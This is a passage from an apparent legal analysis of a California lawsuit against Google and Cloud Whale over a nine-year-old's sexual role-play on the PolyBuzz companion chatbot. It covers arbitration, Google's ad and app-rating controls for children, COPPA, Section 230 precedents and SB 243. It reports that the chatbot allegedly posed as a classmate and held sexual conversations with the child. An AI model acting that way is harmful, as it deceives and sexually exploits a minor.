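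The answer could change if an adult had accepted the terms. In 1965 the California Supreme Court held that a father who enrolled his family in a medical plan bound his child to its arbitration clause. Cloud Whale could cite that case if Connelly had set up the account, but Focal News reports that the girl set it up herself. Even if she installed the app through a parent's Google Play account, that alone would not show that the parent agreed to PolyBuzz's separate terms.

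A federal law passed in 2022 might give Connelly another way to avoid arbitration. It lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault reject an arbitration agreement they made before the dispute arose, but she would have to persuade a judge that a chatbot's messages can count as harassment.

Terms of service often also limit what a company must pay. The girl could disaffirm such a limit along with the rest of the contract. California's Civil Code also bars contracts that excuse a party from responsibility for breaking the law, even negligently, so the terms would be a poor defence to the SB 243 claim.

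## Google's rules for children and the defence open to Google

Google has an elaborate system for keeping adult material away from children, and it publishes most of the rules. Google can cite them as evidence that it took care, and Connelly can cite them as evidence of what Google thought a child needed. Google revises the rules often, so the court would need the versions in force when the girl saw the advertisement and installed the app.

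### What YouTube may show a child

In the United States, a child under 13 can have a Google account only if a parent creates and manages it, usually through Family Link, Google's parental control app. Google's *Understand your choices as a family* says such a child can watch videos on YouTube Kids, a separate app with a smaller selection, or on a restricted version of ordinary YouTube, where the parent picks one of three content levels. Even the widest level leaves out videos marked 18+, according to Google's *What's the difference between a supervised account and a regular YouTube*.

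Those levels apply to videos. Advertisements have separate rules, which are strictest on YouTube Kids. Google's *Advertising on YouTube Kids* requires YouTube's policy team to approve every advertisement in advance, and children cannot tap on one to leave the app, so an advertisement there could not have taken the girl straight to Google Play. But Barmann mentions a YouTube account, not YouTube Kids, so the looser rules for ordinary YouTube probably matter more.

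On supervised accounts, Google turns off advertisements personalised using data about the viewer and blocks some categories of advertisement altogether. Google's *Ad-serving protections for children* lists the blocked categories, which include sexual content intended for adults, dating services, and games or other fiction in the romance genre. Adult chat rooms are also on the list, but only those where people talk to strangers.

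None of the categories mentions companion chatbots, though Google says its examples are not exhaustive. Romantic fiction seems the closest match, since PolyBuzz offers fictional partners, but Google's systems might not recognise it as such from some advertisements. One that showed an anime character and invited viewers to chat might look harmless to anyone who had not examined the app. The 17-and-over label does not clearly place the app in the category for teen and adult media either, because that category mentions films, television and console games but not phone apps.

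On YouTube Kids, however, Google uses age ratings to decide which video games companies may advertise. Connelly could argue that doing the same for apps on supervised accounts would have been easy.

Google's *Ads and made for kids content* also applies the same restricted categories to any video marked as made for children. If the girl was watching one, Google should not have shown her a romantic or sexual advertisement, even if it had her age wrong.

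### When a content rating blocks a download

Independent rating authorities, not Google, assign app ratings based on the developer's answers to a questionnaire about the app's content. Google may remove an app if its developer misrepresents the content.

In the United States, the ratings follow the system of the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which also rates video games. Apps rated "Mature" are generally suitable from age 17 and can include sexual content, according to Google's guide to the ratings. Apps rated "Adults Only" are for people 18 and over and can include graphic sexual content. PolyBuzz had the 17-and-over label on Google Play, while Apple's store listed a minimum age of 18 and frequent sexual content. Connelly's lawyers will probably want to see Cloud Whale's answers to the questionnaire.

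A higher rating might not have kept the girl off PolyBuzz, because ratings mostly just inform people. On a supervised account, a parent can set the highest rating the child may download and can also require approval for new apps. Google lets the parent require approval for all content, only paid content, only in-app purchases, or nothing. PolyBuzz is free, so only the first option would have required approval for it. Google does not state on its approvals page which option is the default for a new account, which could matter because many parents never change default settings.

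Developers can also block an app, without relying on parents, for everyone whose account shows an age under 18. A child who tries to install it then sees a message saying so. Since 28 January 2026, Google's policy on age-restricted apps has covered dating, matchmaking and real-money gambling. *Requirements for apps with incidental dating or matchmaking features* explains that dating and matchmaking apps must use the block. *Policy Deadlines* shows that Google extended the policy to anonymous and random chat apps on 26 August 2026. That list of recent and coming changes has no entry for AI companions.

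Connelly could ask why Google requires dating apps to block children but not apps that simulate a partner. Google might answer that a dating app can lead a child to meet an adult stranger, a physical danger that a chatbot does not create. It could add that Cloud Whale was free to use the block anyway. If Cloud Whale's terms ban under-18s, its failure to use the block would be hard to explain.

### Three possible set-ups

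The public accounts do not establish how the girl's account worked. Three arrangements are plausible, and Google's responsibility differs greatly between them.

If the girl used a supervised account on her own device, Google knew her age both on YouTube and in its app store. It should have blocked the advertisement for PolyBuzz if it had classed the app as romantic or sexual. If the advertisement appeared anyway, Google either misjudged the app or had drawn its categories too narrowly, and either would be Google's own decision.

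Tapping the advertisement could have opened PolyBuzz's store page even with a content filter on, because Google's filters do not hide apps that a child reaches through a direct link. The filter should still have blocked the installation if it was set to "Teen" or lower. A requirement that a parent approve all content would have been a second barrier. If the girl got past either setting, Google's controls failed, and Connelly would have strong evidence of negligence.

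But if nobody had set a limit and free apps needed no approval, the controls worked as Google designed them. Connelly would then have to challenge the design, perhaps by arguing that a nine-year-old's account should never accept a 17-and-over app without a parent's express permission. A parent may also have approved PolyBuzz, knowingly or in a hurry. Google does not ask again once a parent has approved an app, so an old approval could explain a later download. That approval would give Google a good defence over the download, but it would not excuse the advertisement.

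**A child's profile on a parent's device.** Parents can also add a child to their own YouTube app without creating a Google account for the child, according to Google's *Set up supervised kid accounts*. The family switches between profiles on the "Who's Watching" page. The child's profile identifies the viewer to YouTube as a child, but the app store on the same phone may be using the parent's account.

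The advertising rules for children should apply to this profile. If the advertisement appeared anyway and the girl tapped it, Google Play would have treated her as an adult installing an app for people aged 17 and over. The advertisement was therefore the last point at which Google clearly knew it was dealing with a child. A parent can limit downloads on the whole device and protect the limit with a PIN, but would then have to change the setting to install adult apps herself. Connelly would have a strong claim over the advertisement but a much weaker one over the download.

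She could still argue that Google should have foreseen the problem and disabled links in advertisements on children's profiles, as it does on YouTube Kids. In an FAQ archived in 2021, Google said it allowed only one account on a supervised child's device because the child could switch to a second account and download apps without approval. That rule concerned the child's own device, but Google evidently understood the danger of giving a child access to an adult's store account. Google might reply that parents who hand a child an unlocked phone should also understand that danger.

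This arrangement would also explain why the girl allegedly saw no age check in the store.

If the girl used an ordinary account for which she or someone else had entered an adult's birth date, YouTube would have personalised her advertisements and not applied the categories for children. The rules for videos made for children would still have protected her while she watched them. According to Google's *Ad protections for children and teens*, the company may also limit some advertisements, including those for adult content, for people who are not signed in or who its systems indicate are under 18. In August 2025, YouTube began estimating American users' ages from their activity, so it may have suspected that she was a minor whatever her account showed.

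If the girl's account had a false adult birth date, the store's 17-and-over label would only have informed her, because an adult's account needs nobody's permission. Google's defence would be strongest in that case, unless its records show that it had doubted her age. But a false adult birth date fits poorly with the allegation that her YouTube account was associated with a child under 13. Connelly's lawyers probably would not have emphasised that association if the account identified her as an adult, though the association could have come from an estimate of her age.

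### The 2019 settlement and federal privacy law

YouTube's "made for kids" label resulted from a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and New York State. In September 2019, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York. The two authorities alleged that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels without their parents' consent and used the data to target advertisements. YouTube had promoted itself to toy companies as a leading way to reach children, while telling at least one advertising company that it had no users under 13. The settlement required YouTube to create a system for channel owners to identify videos made for children. Google did not admit breaking the law.

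The settlement is weak evidence about an advertisement shown years later, but it makes it harder for Google to suggest that it had no reason to expect young children on ordinary YouTube.

The law behind that case is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It applies to operators of online services aimed at children under 13 and to operators who actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. They must normally notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting this information, which includes the identifiers advertisers use to follow someone from one website to another. The FTC tightened its COPPA rules in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate parental consent to share a child's data with others, for example for targeted advertising, unless the service cannot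 work without sharing it.

COPPA still lets a company match an advertisement to the video without asking a parent. It restricts how companies use children's data far more than what they advertise to children. The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive advertisements, but in 1980, after the agency proposed restrictions on television commercials, Congress curtailed its power to make general rules against unfair advertising to children. The rules that should have kept an advertisement for a sexual chatbot away from a nine-year-old were therefore mainly Google's own.

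Families cannot sue under COPPA, but in 2022 a federal appeals court held, in a case about YouTube, that they can bring state-law claims over conduct that COPPA also forbids. Connelly might bring such a claim if Google had used data about her daughter to choose the advertisement. But a breach of COPPA would probably not create a presumption of negligence in her case, because Congress passed the law to protect children's privacy, while the harm she alleges came from sexual conversations.

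Advertising records may not easily prove that Google used such data. In 2023 Adalytics, a company that studies online advertising, alleged that YouTube was still personalising advertisements on children's videos, based on campaign reports that linked views on children's channels to particular audiences. Google called the allegation false in *Ads serving and reporting on YouTube channels with made for kids content* and said that Adalytics had misunderstood how the advertising worked. Google could say the same about a campaign report in Connelly's case, so her lawyers will need records of how its systems chose the advertisement for this girl.

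### Rules that Google can cite and may have to explain

Google has not answered Connelly's allegations, so its defence can only be inferred from its published rules and general legal principles. It would probably argue that it bans showing children unsuitable advertisements and gives parents tools to control downloads, and that if anyone broke the rules, it was Cloud Whale, the app's maker. Google could also invoke Section 230.

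Blaming the advertiser would work best if Cloud Whale had disguised what it was selling or answered the rating questionnaire dishonestly. Google requires advertisers to follow its policies and the law. But its page on protecting children tells advertisers that "there's no action required on your part", because Google does the sorting itself. An advertiser who described its app honestly could fairly expect Google to keep the advertisement away from supervised accounts. (It is also unclear whether Cloud Whale or someone else bought the advertisement.)

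Google can make a similar argument about the app. Its *Developer Program Policy* bans apps with sexual content, including services "intended to be sexually gratifying". It also bans apps that appeal to children but contain adult themes. Google's rules for AI apps list those "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying" as an example of a violation. Cloud Whale's paid "Passion model", which Qustodio described as mostly for sexual role-play, is hard to reconcile with the ban on sexual content.

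Yet Google may prefer not to argue too hard that PolyBuzz broke the store's rules. If it did, Google still let it reach more than 50 million downloads. The marketing promised "unrestricted" chats, so a reviewer could have become suspicious from that alone. Google could instead argue that PolyBuzz complied, since the word "primarily" leaves room for an app that also offers horror and fantasy characters. But it would then have to defend a decision to carry the app, and it could no longer blame Cloud Whale for breaking the rules.

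California juries may treat a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required. The California Supreme Court took this view in 1968 in a case about a fatal collision with a police car. Breaking such a rule does not prove negligence, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. Google could also argue that companies will publish fewer protections if plaintiffs can use them as evidence. This concern is reasonable, but parents choose a supervised account partly because of what Google promises about it.

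Google's best defence against the claims about the conversations is that another company made the app. This defence is weaker against the claims about the advertisement and the download, which passed through Google's own systems. Earlier cases may give little guidance. The news agency AFP reported that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits by teenagers' families, and a settlement leaves such questions undecided.

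### How much a parent has to do

Google could tell a jury that a nine-year-old needs supervision and that Connelly had the means to provide it. It might ask whether she had set a content limit, required approval for free apps or looked at the device during the days of role-play. None of the published accounts includes this information. In 1971, the California Supreme Court ended the general rule that children could not sue their parents for negligence. The court's test was what an ordinarily reasonable and prudent parent would have done in similar circumstances, and a jury could apply it to Connelly when dividing the fault.

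The mother would reply that parents rely on the controls a company gives them. Google's *Parental controls & settings for supervised kid accounts on YouTube* describes ways to limit videos, block channels, clear the viewing history and restrict time on short videos, but no setting for advertisements. A family can avoid most advertisements by paying for a YouTube Premium family plan, but few jurors would think a mother careless for using the free version. If the girl had a supervised account or profile, her mother had little reason to expect an advertisement for a sexual chatbot.

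The point about the download is harder for Connelly to argue, because Google did provide relevant settings, though they are not simple. A limit that a parent sets directly on one Android device does not carry over to another, and a Family Link limit works only where the child is signed in to her own account. Google's page on approvals says that the settings "only apply to purchases made through Google Play's billing system", then explains how parents approve free apps. A careful parent could wrongly conclude from the first statement that the settings do not cover free apps.

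Some states have passed laws that would move part of this work to the app stores by making them check users' ages and pass age ranges to apps. Google and Apple have objected that this could harm users' privacy, according to Android Authority. That objection is serious if every adult has to prove their age, but much weaker if a parent has already given Google the child's birth date.

A jury could reasonably find that the mother was not at fault over the advertisement but bore some fault for the download. That would reduce the award without defeating the claim.

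### Google's answer in the Chromebook case

In a separate case, parents sued Google in November over their 13-year-old daughter's use of its AI on a school Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's software. Google spokesperson Jose Castaneda told AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. Google also argued that AI Mode, a feature of its search engine, has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to get around them. Andrew Liddell, a lawyer for the family, answered that the girl had been able to return to AI Mode repeatedly and that the safeguards were "obviously insufficient".

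Google would rely on existing protections in Connelly's case too. In the Chromebook case, however, it cannot blame another developer, because the AI was its own. Unlike the Chromebook family, Connelly therefore has to connect Google to a harm that occurred in another company's service.

The two cases are more alike on supervision. The girl's school had blocked Google's Gemini app and ChatGPT on her laptop, but she could still use the search engine and its AI tools. If Google argued that the school should have blocked more, the family could reply that the school had used the controls and that Google's AI was still available through its search engine. Connelly could make a similar argument if she had set up a child's profile on YouTube and an advertisement there led to a store that used her own account.

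In the week of the Chromebook suit, Google announced that it would switch off some tools for students by default, though not the AI features in search. Google could also change its rules on companion chatbots while Connelly's case is pending. California's Evidence Code would bar her from using such a change to prove negligence, a rule meant to avoid discouraging companies from making their products safer. But the California Supreme Court held in 1974 that the rule does not apply to strict liability, so she might be able to use the change in her product claim.

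## Whether federal law shields Google for other companies' advertisements and apps

Google's other defences mostly depend on records that remain private, such as the age on the girl's account, but a Section 230 defence could succeed without them. If a judge decides on a demurrer that Section 230 covers both the advertisement and the download, Connelly's claims against Google end, and she can pursue only Cloud Whale, which may be unable to pay.

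### The text and the three-part test

In 1995, a New York court let a defamation claim go ahead against the online service Prodigy over a user's post, partly because Prodigy removed some offensive posts from its message boards. Under that reasoning, a service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress passed Section 230 the next year so that services could remove offensive material without becoming liable for whatever they missed.

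The provision bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that another "information content provider" supplied. It also overrides conflicting state law, so it can defeat negligence and product liability claims under California law.

In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2026) restated the usual test in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Section 230 protects a defendant if it provides an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information at issue. Google meets the first condition because YouTube and Google Play are online services.

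Most disputes over Section 230 are about what it means to treat a company as a publisher. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit told courts to ask where the company's duty comes from and what it requires. A duty that comes from a contract, or from designing a product, may be unrelated to publishing. But if the company could meet the duty only by monitoring other people's content, Section 230 bars the claim.

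A company can also lose protection by helping to develop the harmful content, but only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Offering neutral tools that people can use well or badly does not meet that standard.

A Los Angeles judge does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, even on federal law, though California judges take its opinions seriously. The judge must follow California's higher courts and the US Supreme Court, which declined to address Section 230 in a 2023 case against Google. In 2006 the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protects even a distributor that knew the content was defamatory. Zaharoff's accusation that Google knew the girl was a minor would therefore not defeat the defence by itself. It could still help, because a company that already has a child's age does not need to read anyone's content to know it.

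### Running an advertisement for PolyBuzz

Connelly might argue that Google should have refused the advertisement or looked more closely at the app behind it. *Calise* is a serious obstacle. In that case, Facebook users sued Meta over fraudulent advertisements. They alleged that Meta had sought business from disreputable advertisers, even when it knew they were breaking its policies, and that scammers had used its targeting to reach vulnerable people. The Ninth Circuit held that a duty to vet other companies' advertisements concerns publishing, and that seeking out certain advertisers did not contribute materially to the fraud. Meta's sale of the advertising space did not change the result.

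Connelly may have a stronger argument about who supplied the content, because Google may have helped make the advertisement. App advertisers usually give Google text, pictures and videos, which its software combines into advertisements. A recent case against Meta suggests that such help could weaken Google's claim to immunity. According to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), scammers promoting a Chinese penny stock first reached their victims through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In one, the television investor Kevin O'Leary appeared to recommend a private group for stock tips. A federal judge in California held in March that by offering AI enhancements for deceptive advertisements, Meta had taken part in what made them illegal.

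Connelly would have to show that Google's software materially changed the PolyBuzz advertisement. Resizing Cloud Whale's picture to fit a phone screen would hardly count, but writing a line that made the app sound like a children's game might. If Google only displayed what the advertiser had sent, Section 230 would probably defeat a claim that it should have rejected the advertisement.

### Choosing a nine-year-old as the viewer

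The advertisement might have done no harm if Google had shown it to an adult, so Connelly would do better to challenge Google's choice of viewer. She can cite a California decision about a similar choice.

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman without life insurance, sued Facebook because it had not shown her several insurance advertisements. One went only to people aged 25 to 45, and others only to men. Facebook required every advertiser to set the age and sex of its audience. The default was all adults, but Facebook's training for advertisers encouraged them to narrow it. Liapes also alleged that Facebook's algorithm relied heavily on age and sex to decide who in the chosen audience saw an advertisement, whether or not the advertiser had asked it to.

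The trial judge dismissed Liapes's claims on a demurrer, partly because he considered Facebook's advertising tools neutral and so protected by Section 230. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). It compared Facebook with Roommates.com, a flat-sharing website that lost part of its protection because its menus allowed users to discriminate. Slashdot quotes the court as finding "little difference" between those menus and Facebook's advertising tools.

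Google would reply that Liapes objected to Facebook's use of her age and sex, which was itself the illegal act, whereas Connelly objects that Google did not use her daughter's age to keep the advertisement from her. Google's policy is also to turn off personalised advertising on supervised accounts, so its software may have matched the advertisement to the video rather than to the girl. If so, *Liapes* would help Connelly much less.

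*Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the decision ignores the difference between publishing and retail sales. It warns that any advertising network that targets by age could now break California's anti-discrimination law. Google might also argue that it can't fairly be liable both for using people's ages and for failing to use them, but that law forbids only arbitrary discrimination, and keeping a nine-year-old away from a sexual chatbot is not arbitrary.

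An older decision by the California Court of Appeal, from 2009, favours Google. The court rejected claims by girls who said that men they had met on the social network MySpace had sexually assaulted them. The girls argued that MySpace should have checked ages and made young users' profiles private by default. The court held that Section 230 barred their claims because they were asking MySpace to restrict who could see and contact whom. A trial judge who thinks that this case and *Liapes* conflict may choose which to follow.

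The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025). A 15-year-old boy had joined the dating app Grindr by saying he was an adult, and the app matched him with men who, he alleged, raped him. He argued that the matching feature was defective. The judges held that preventing matches between adults and children would require Grindr to monitor users' content, so Section 230 barred his claims.

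Connelly can distinguish the MySpace and Grindr cases if Google had her daughter's age. Those companies would first have had to find out which users were children, while Google could have compared the age on the account with the app's 17-and-over label.

She could support this argument with a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision about holiday lets. Santa Monica made booking websites such as Airbnb refuse bookings for homes not on its register. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the websites, because they could check each booking against the register without monitoring their listings. Google would answer that a booking is separate from the listing, whereas deciding not to show someone an advertisement is a decision about publishing it. That is a good answer under federal case law, though many of the judges who apply that case law have come to dislike it.

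In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, members of the Rohingya minority sought at least $150 billion, alleging that Facebook's algorithm had promoted posts inciting violence against them in Myanmar. Judge Nelson and two colleagues held in April 2026 that recommending posts is publishing, even when users have not asked for them. But all three also wrote or joined separate opinions saying that the Ninth Circuit had stretched Section 230 too far. The plaintiffs asked the full court to reconsider, and Meta was opposing that request in June, as Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

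One of the three, Judge Marsha Berzon, preferred the approach of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. That court had allowed a mother to sue TikTok after its algorithm showed her ten-year-old daughter videos of a choking "challenge" and the girl died trying it. The court reasoned that TikTok's choice of videos was its own expression, not information from someone else. Connelly's judge could apply the same reasoning to Google's choice of advertisement, since no Ninth Circuit decision prevents a state court from doing so.

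Google's arguments in another case may make that easier for her. In November it sued to block a California law that restricts video feeds for under-16s and allows fines of up to $50,000 per affected child. Google argues that choosing YouTube's next video is publishing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google sues to block California's under-16 feed ban on YouTube*, which is consistent with its Section 230 defence. But if Google also claims free-speech protection because the choice is its own message, Connelly can ask why such a choice should count as someone else's information in her case.

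### Offering the app for download

A dispute over gambling apps suggests that Google has a better defence for the download. Players sued Apple, Google and Meta over "social casinos", apps that sell virtual chips for simulated slot machines. Other companies make and run the games, but the three defendants process the payments and keep 30 percent.

In 2022 Judge Edward Davila, of the federal trial court in northern California, held that Section 230 barred claims that the defendants had promoted the apps in their stores or helped developers earn more from them. It did not bar claims that they had processed illegal payments. He kept to that view in *In re Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2025). He wrote that processing payments is an ordinary business activity that companies such as PayPal carry out without publishing anything, and that the defendants could avoid checking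 apps' content by leaving payments to other companies, even if that cost them billions of dollars.

The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether Davila was right. In May 2024 it dismissed the companies' first appeal because he had ruled on theories instead of specific claims. It then agreed to hear a second appeal, which was still pending when the players' lawyers filed their brief in July 2026. Google (2026) argues in its brief that distributing content for pay is also publishing.

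A victory for Google in that appeal would strengthen its defence against Connelly, but a defeat would not help her much, because PolyBuzz is free to download and nobody has reported that the girl bought anything. The players' lawyers also do not object to the apps being in the stores. Balabanian, Logan and colleagues say in their *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Response Brief* (2026) that the companies can avoid liability without removing or changing any app.

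In another recent case, users alleged that Google had advertised its app store as safe while allowing "pig butchering" apps, which scammers use to draw victims into fake cryptocurrency investments. In September, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims under Section 230 but let the users rewrite them, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. If Connelly argues only that Google should have kept a dangerous app out of its store, she will face the same defence.

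She might do better by challenging the store's controls instead of its selection of apps. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men had died in a car crash shortly after reaching 123 miles an hour. One had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving, partly because many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed of 100 miles an hour or more. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because Snap had designed the filter itself and the danger did not depend on what anyone posted.

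Google likewise designed the software that controls whether a child's account can install an app. If the girl had a supervised account and a download limit failed, Connelly could argue that she is suing over Google's faulty software, not over anything the app's maker wrote. Google would point out that the filter in *Lemmon* was dangerous even if nobody sent a message, whereas a failed download limit harms a child only because of what is in the app. The Ninth Circuit has used that distinction to reject other design claims, so Connelly's argument from *Lemmon* is plausible but could still fail.

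*Bolger*, the California decision about Amazon's exploding battery, is more useful for her product liability claim. The judges held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim depended on Amazon's role in supplying the battery, not on the words of the product listing. Google would reply that an app, unlike a battery, consists almost entirely of information. Google can also say that the chatbot's words came from another company, whatever protection Cloud Whale itself may have for them.

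### The Los Angeles social media litigation

The Los Angeles court where Connelly sued has already rejected a Section 230 defence from Google. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the California state cases in which young people say social media harmed them. In October 2023 she refused to dismiss their negligence claims against Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap. She reasoned that features such as endless feeds and notifications could keep children hooked regardless of what the videos or posts contained, so the companies could be liable for the design without being liable for other people's content. She dismissed the strict product liability claims on other grounds.

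The first of these cases went to trial early in 2026 against Meta and YouTube, after TikTok and Snap had settled. Because of Section 230, the court told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the posts and videos the plaintiff had seen. In March the jury found that both companies had designed their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users of the danger.

The verdict shows that a plaintiff can get past Section 230 and win against YouTube in this court, but Connelly can't easily copy the argument. The young woman's lawyers could argue that the design would have harmed her even if every video had been innocent, whereas an advertisement for an innocent app would not have harmed Connelly's daughter. Connelly needs to persuade the judge that Google's own choice to show this advertisement to a child is separate enough from the advertisement itself. Another judge in the same court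 also does not have to follow Kuhl.

The companies' appeals against the verdict could change that, because a published decision by the California Court of Appeal would bind the judge in Connelly's case. A ruling for YouTube on Section 230 could badly damage her case. A ruling for the plaintiff in the appeal would help Connelly most if the court distinguished a company's own choices from other people's content.

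Settlements may leave few other cases to clarify the law. In June, YouTube settled with a 15-year-old from Florida shortly before a second trial was due to begin, according to *Google's YouTube reaches settlement in lawsuit alleging child social media addiction* (Mion, 2026). In November, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. That decision is a poor guide to Connelly's case because a school district is much further removed from the harm than a child who used the service.

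In a separate group of federal cases, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to rule on Section 230 before any trial. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, dismissed Meta's appeals in August because the court had no power to hear them yet. The court held that Section 230 can protect a company from liability but does not give it a right to avoid being sued. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) explains that the companies must wait until after the trials for an answer on whether Section 230 protects them.

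California's rules are similar. A company that loses a demurrer can't appeal right away. It can ask the Court of Appeal to step in early, but the court seldom does. If Google's first attempt to get the case dismissed fails, it will probably have to hand over the advertising and account records before it can appeal. Those records could matter more to Connelly than the ruling, because her negligence claim depends on them.

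### Which claims are most and least exposed

Connelly's claim that Google was negligent in offering PolyBuzz at all is the one federal law is most likely to block. It would require Google to review an app and decide whether to carry it, which is very close to the Ninth Circuit's definition of publishing. A claim that Google should have rejected the advertisement has almost the same problem.

Her claim that Google took on the task of protecting children and did it carelessly is also weaker because of *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). In that case, a man had posted false profiles of his former girlfriend, Cecilia Barnes, with nude photographs. A Yahoo employee told her the company would deal with them, but they stayed online for about two more months. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred Barnes's claim that Yahoo had been careless in a task it had taken on, because the task was removing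 content. Google could argue that blocking an adult app on a child's account is the same kind of task.

Section 230 is somewhat less likely to bar the product liability claim, because *Bolger* is a California decision and concerned a company's role in supplying a product. But if the judge decides that an app is information, *Bolger* may not help. Google also has strong defences to that claim that don't depend on Section 230.

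Federal law is least likely to bar Connelly's claim that Google negligently showed an adult advertisement on an account that it knew belonged to a young child. Google itself chose to show the advertisement there, and it could have avoided doing so by using an age it already had. *Liapes* gives a Los Angeles judge some authority for treating the choice as Google's own. The claim is still far from safe, and it would be much weaker if Google had only guessed the girl's age or if its software had misread the advertisement. To fix a misreading, Google would have to examine advertisements more closely, and the court in *Calise* rejected a duty to do that.

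A claim based on a promise would be safer still. The Ninth Circuit let Barnes argue that Yahoo had broken a promise, and it let the users in *Calise* pursue Meta for breach of contract. It also let families sue the makers of Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, for falsely promising to expose and ban bullies, although it rejected their product liability claims. Google tells parents that it blocks certain kinds of advertisement on supervised accounts. If Connelly relied on that statement, she could try to add a claim for misrepresentation or breach of contract.

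To sue Google for breaking a promise, she would need a statement definite enough to count as one, and a general assurance that Google Play is safe would probably not qualify. California courts also rarely award damages for emotional distress when someone breaks a contract, and distress is the main harm she alleges. A misrepresentation claim might avoid that limit on damages, but she would have to prove that Google's statement was false and that she relied on it.

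### Proposals to change Section 230

Congress last narrowed Section 230 in 2018, for cases about sex trafficking and prostitution. That change would not help Connelly, who alleges neither. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. A narrower bill from Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly would make large social media companies liable for some bodily injuries and deaths that their recommendation algorithms cause, but not for distress alone.

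Courts were still applying the existing provision in the autumn of 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Courts normally apply a new law to earlier events only if Congress clearly tells them to, so even a quick repeal would probably come too late for Connelly.

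## What California's chatbot law requires and what the companies had to know about the child's age

Connelly's claim under California's chatbot law avoids two weaknesses in her other claims because she does not have to show that an app is a product or that the breach threatened physical injury. But the duties that matter most to her case apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, and the duty concerning sexual content may not cover written conversation.

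### Which chatbot law applies

California has two companion chatbot laws. SB 243 dates from October 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide, on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Barmann's description of the law as "enacted this year" fits the wrong one, because SB 1119 cannot govern conversations that were over when Connelly sued in December 2026.

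Her claim must therefore rest on SB 243, and the reporters probably confused the year it was signed with the year it took effect. The family suing Google over the school Chromebook relies on the same law. Their lawyers at EdTech Law Center say more precisely that it "took effect in 2026".

Two other bills from 2026 are unlikely to matter. SB 300, which would have tightened SB 243, was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*. AB 2023, a companion bill to Adam's Law, was in the Senate in June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). A California bill passed in 2026 normally takes effect on 1 January 2027 at the earliest, unless lawmakers declare it urgent.

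### The duties in SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. PolyBuzz clearly fits this definition. The law excludes customer service bots, some voice assistants, and video game characters that cannot discuss sex or subjects unrelated to the game.

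The law applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. Some of its requirements apply whatever the user's age. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and disclose on the app or website that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

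If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell her that she is talking to an AI, remind her at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against certain sexual content.

Connelly's claim over the suitability warning may be her simplest, because she would not have to prove that Cloud Whale knew her daughter's age. Her lawyer says that the girl saw no warning or disclaimer. Cloud Whale might point to the 17-and-over label on Google Play, but people only download the chatbot there, and the law requires the disclosure where they use it. Causation is harder to prove, as in her product liability claim over warnings, because the law lets people sue only if they were injured "as a result of" a violation.

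SB 243 requires a chatbot's operator to disclose that it is not human if "a reasonable person" would be misled into thinking it was. The character allegedly posed as a classmate, which a young child might have believed, though an adult who had picked the same character from a menu in an AI app probably would not have. A judge would have to decide whether "a reasonable person" can mean a reasonable nine-year-old. California courts already use a child's standard when they judge whether a child was careless, but that rule serves a different purpose.

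Someone who proves she suffered "injury in fact" from a violation of SB 243 can get a court order to stop the violations, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. California's Unfair Competition Law also requires "injury in fact", but adds that the person must have lost money or property. SB 243 doesn't, so the girl's distress should be enough, and her therapy bills would strengthen the claim.

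### How the number of violations changes the award

Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) warned companies of "potentially steep damages". SB 243 sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation but does not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether that minimum is steep.

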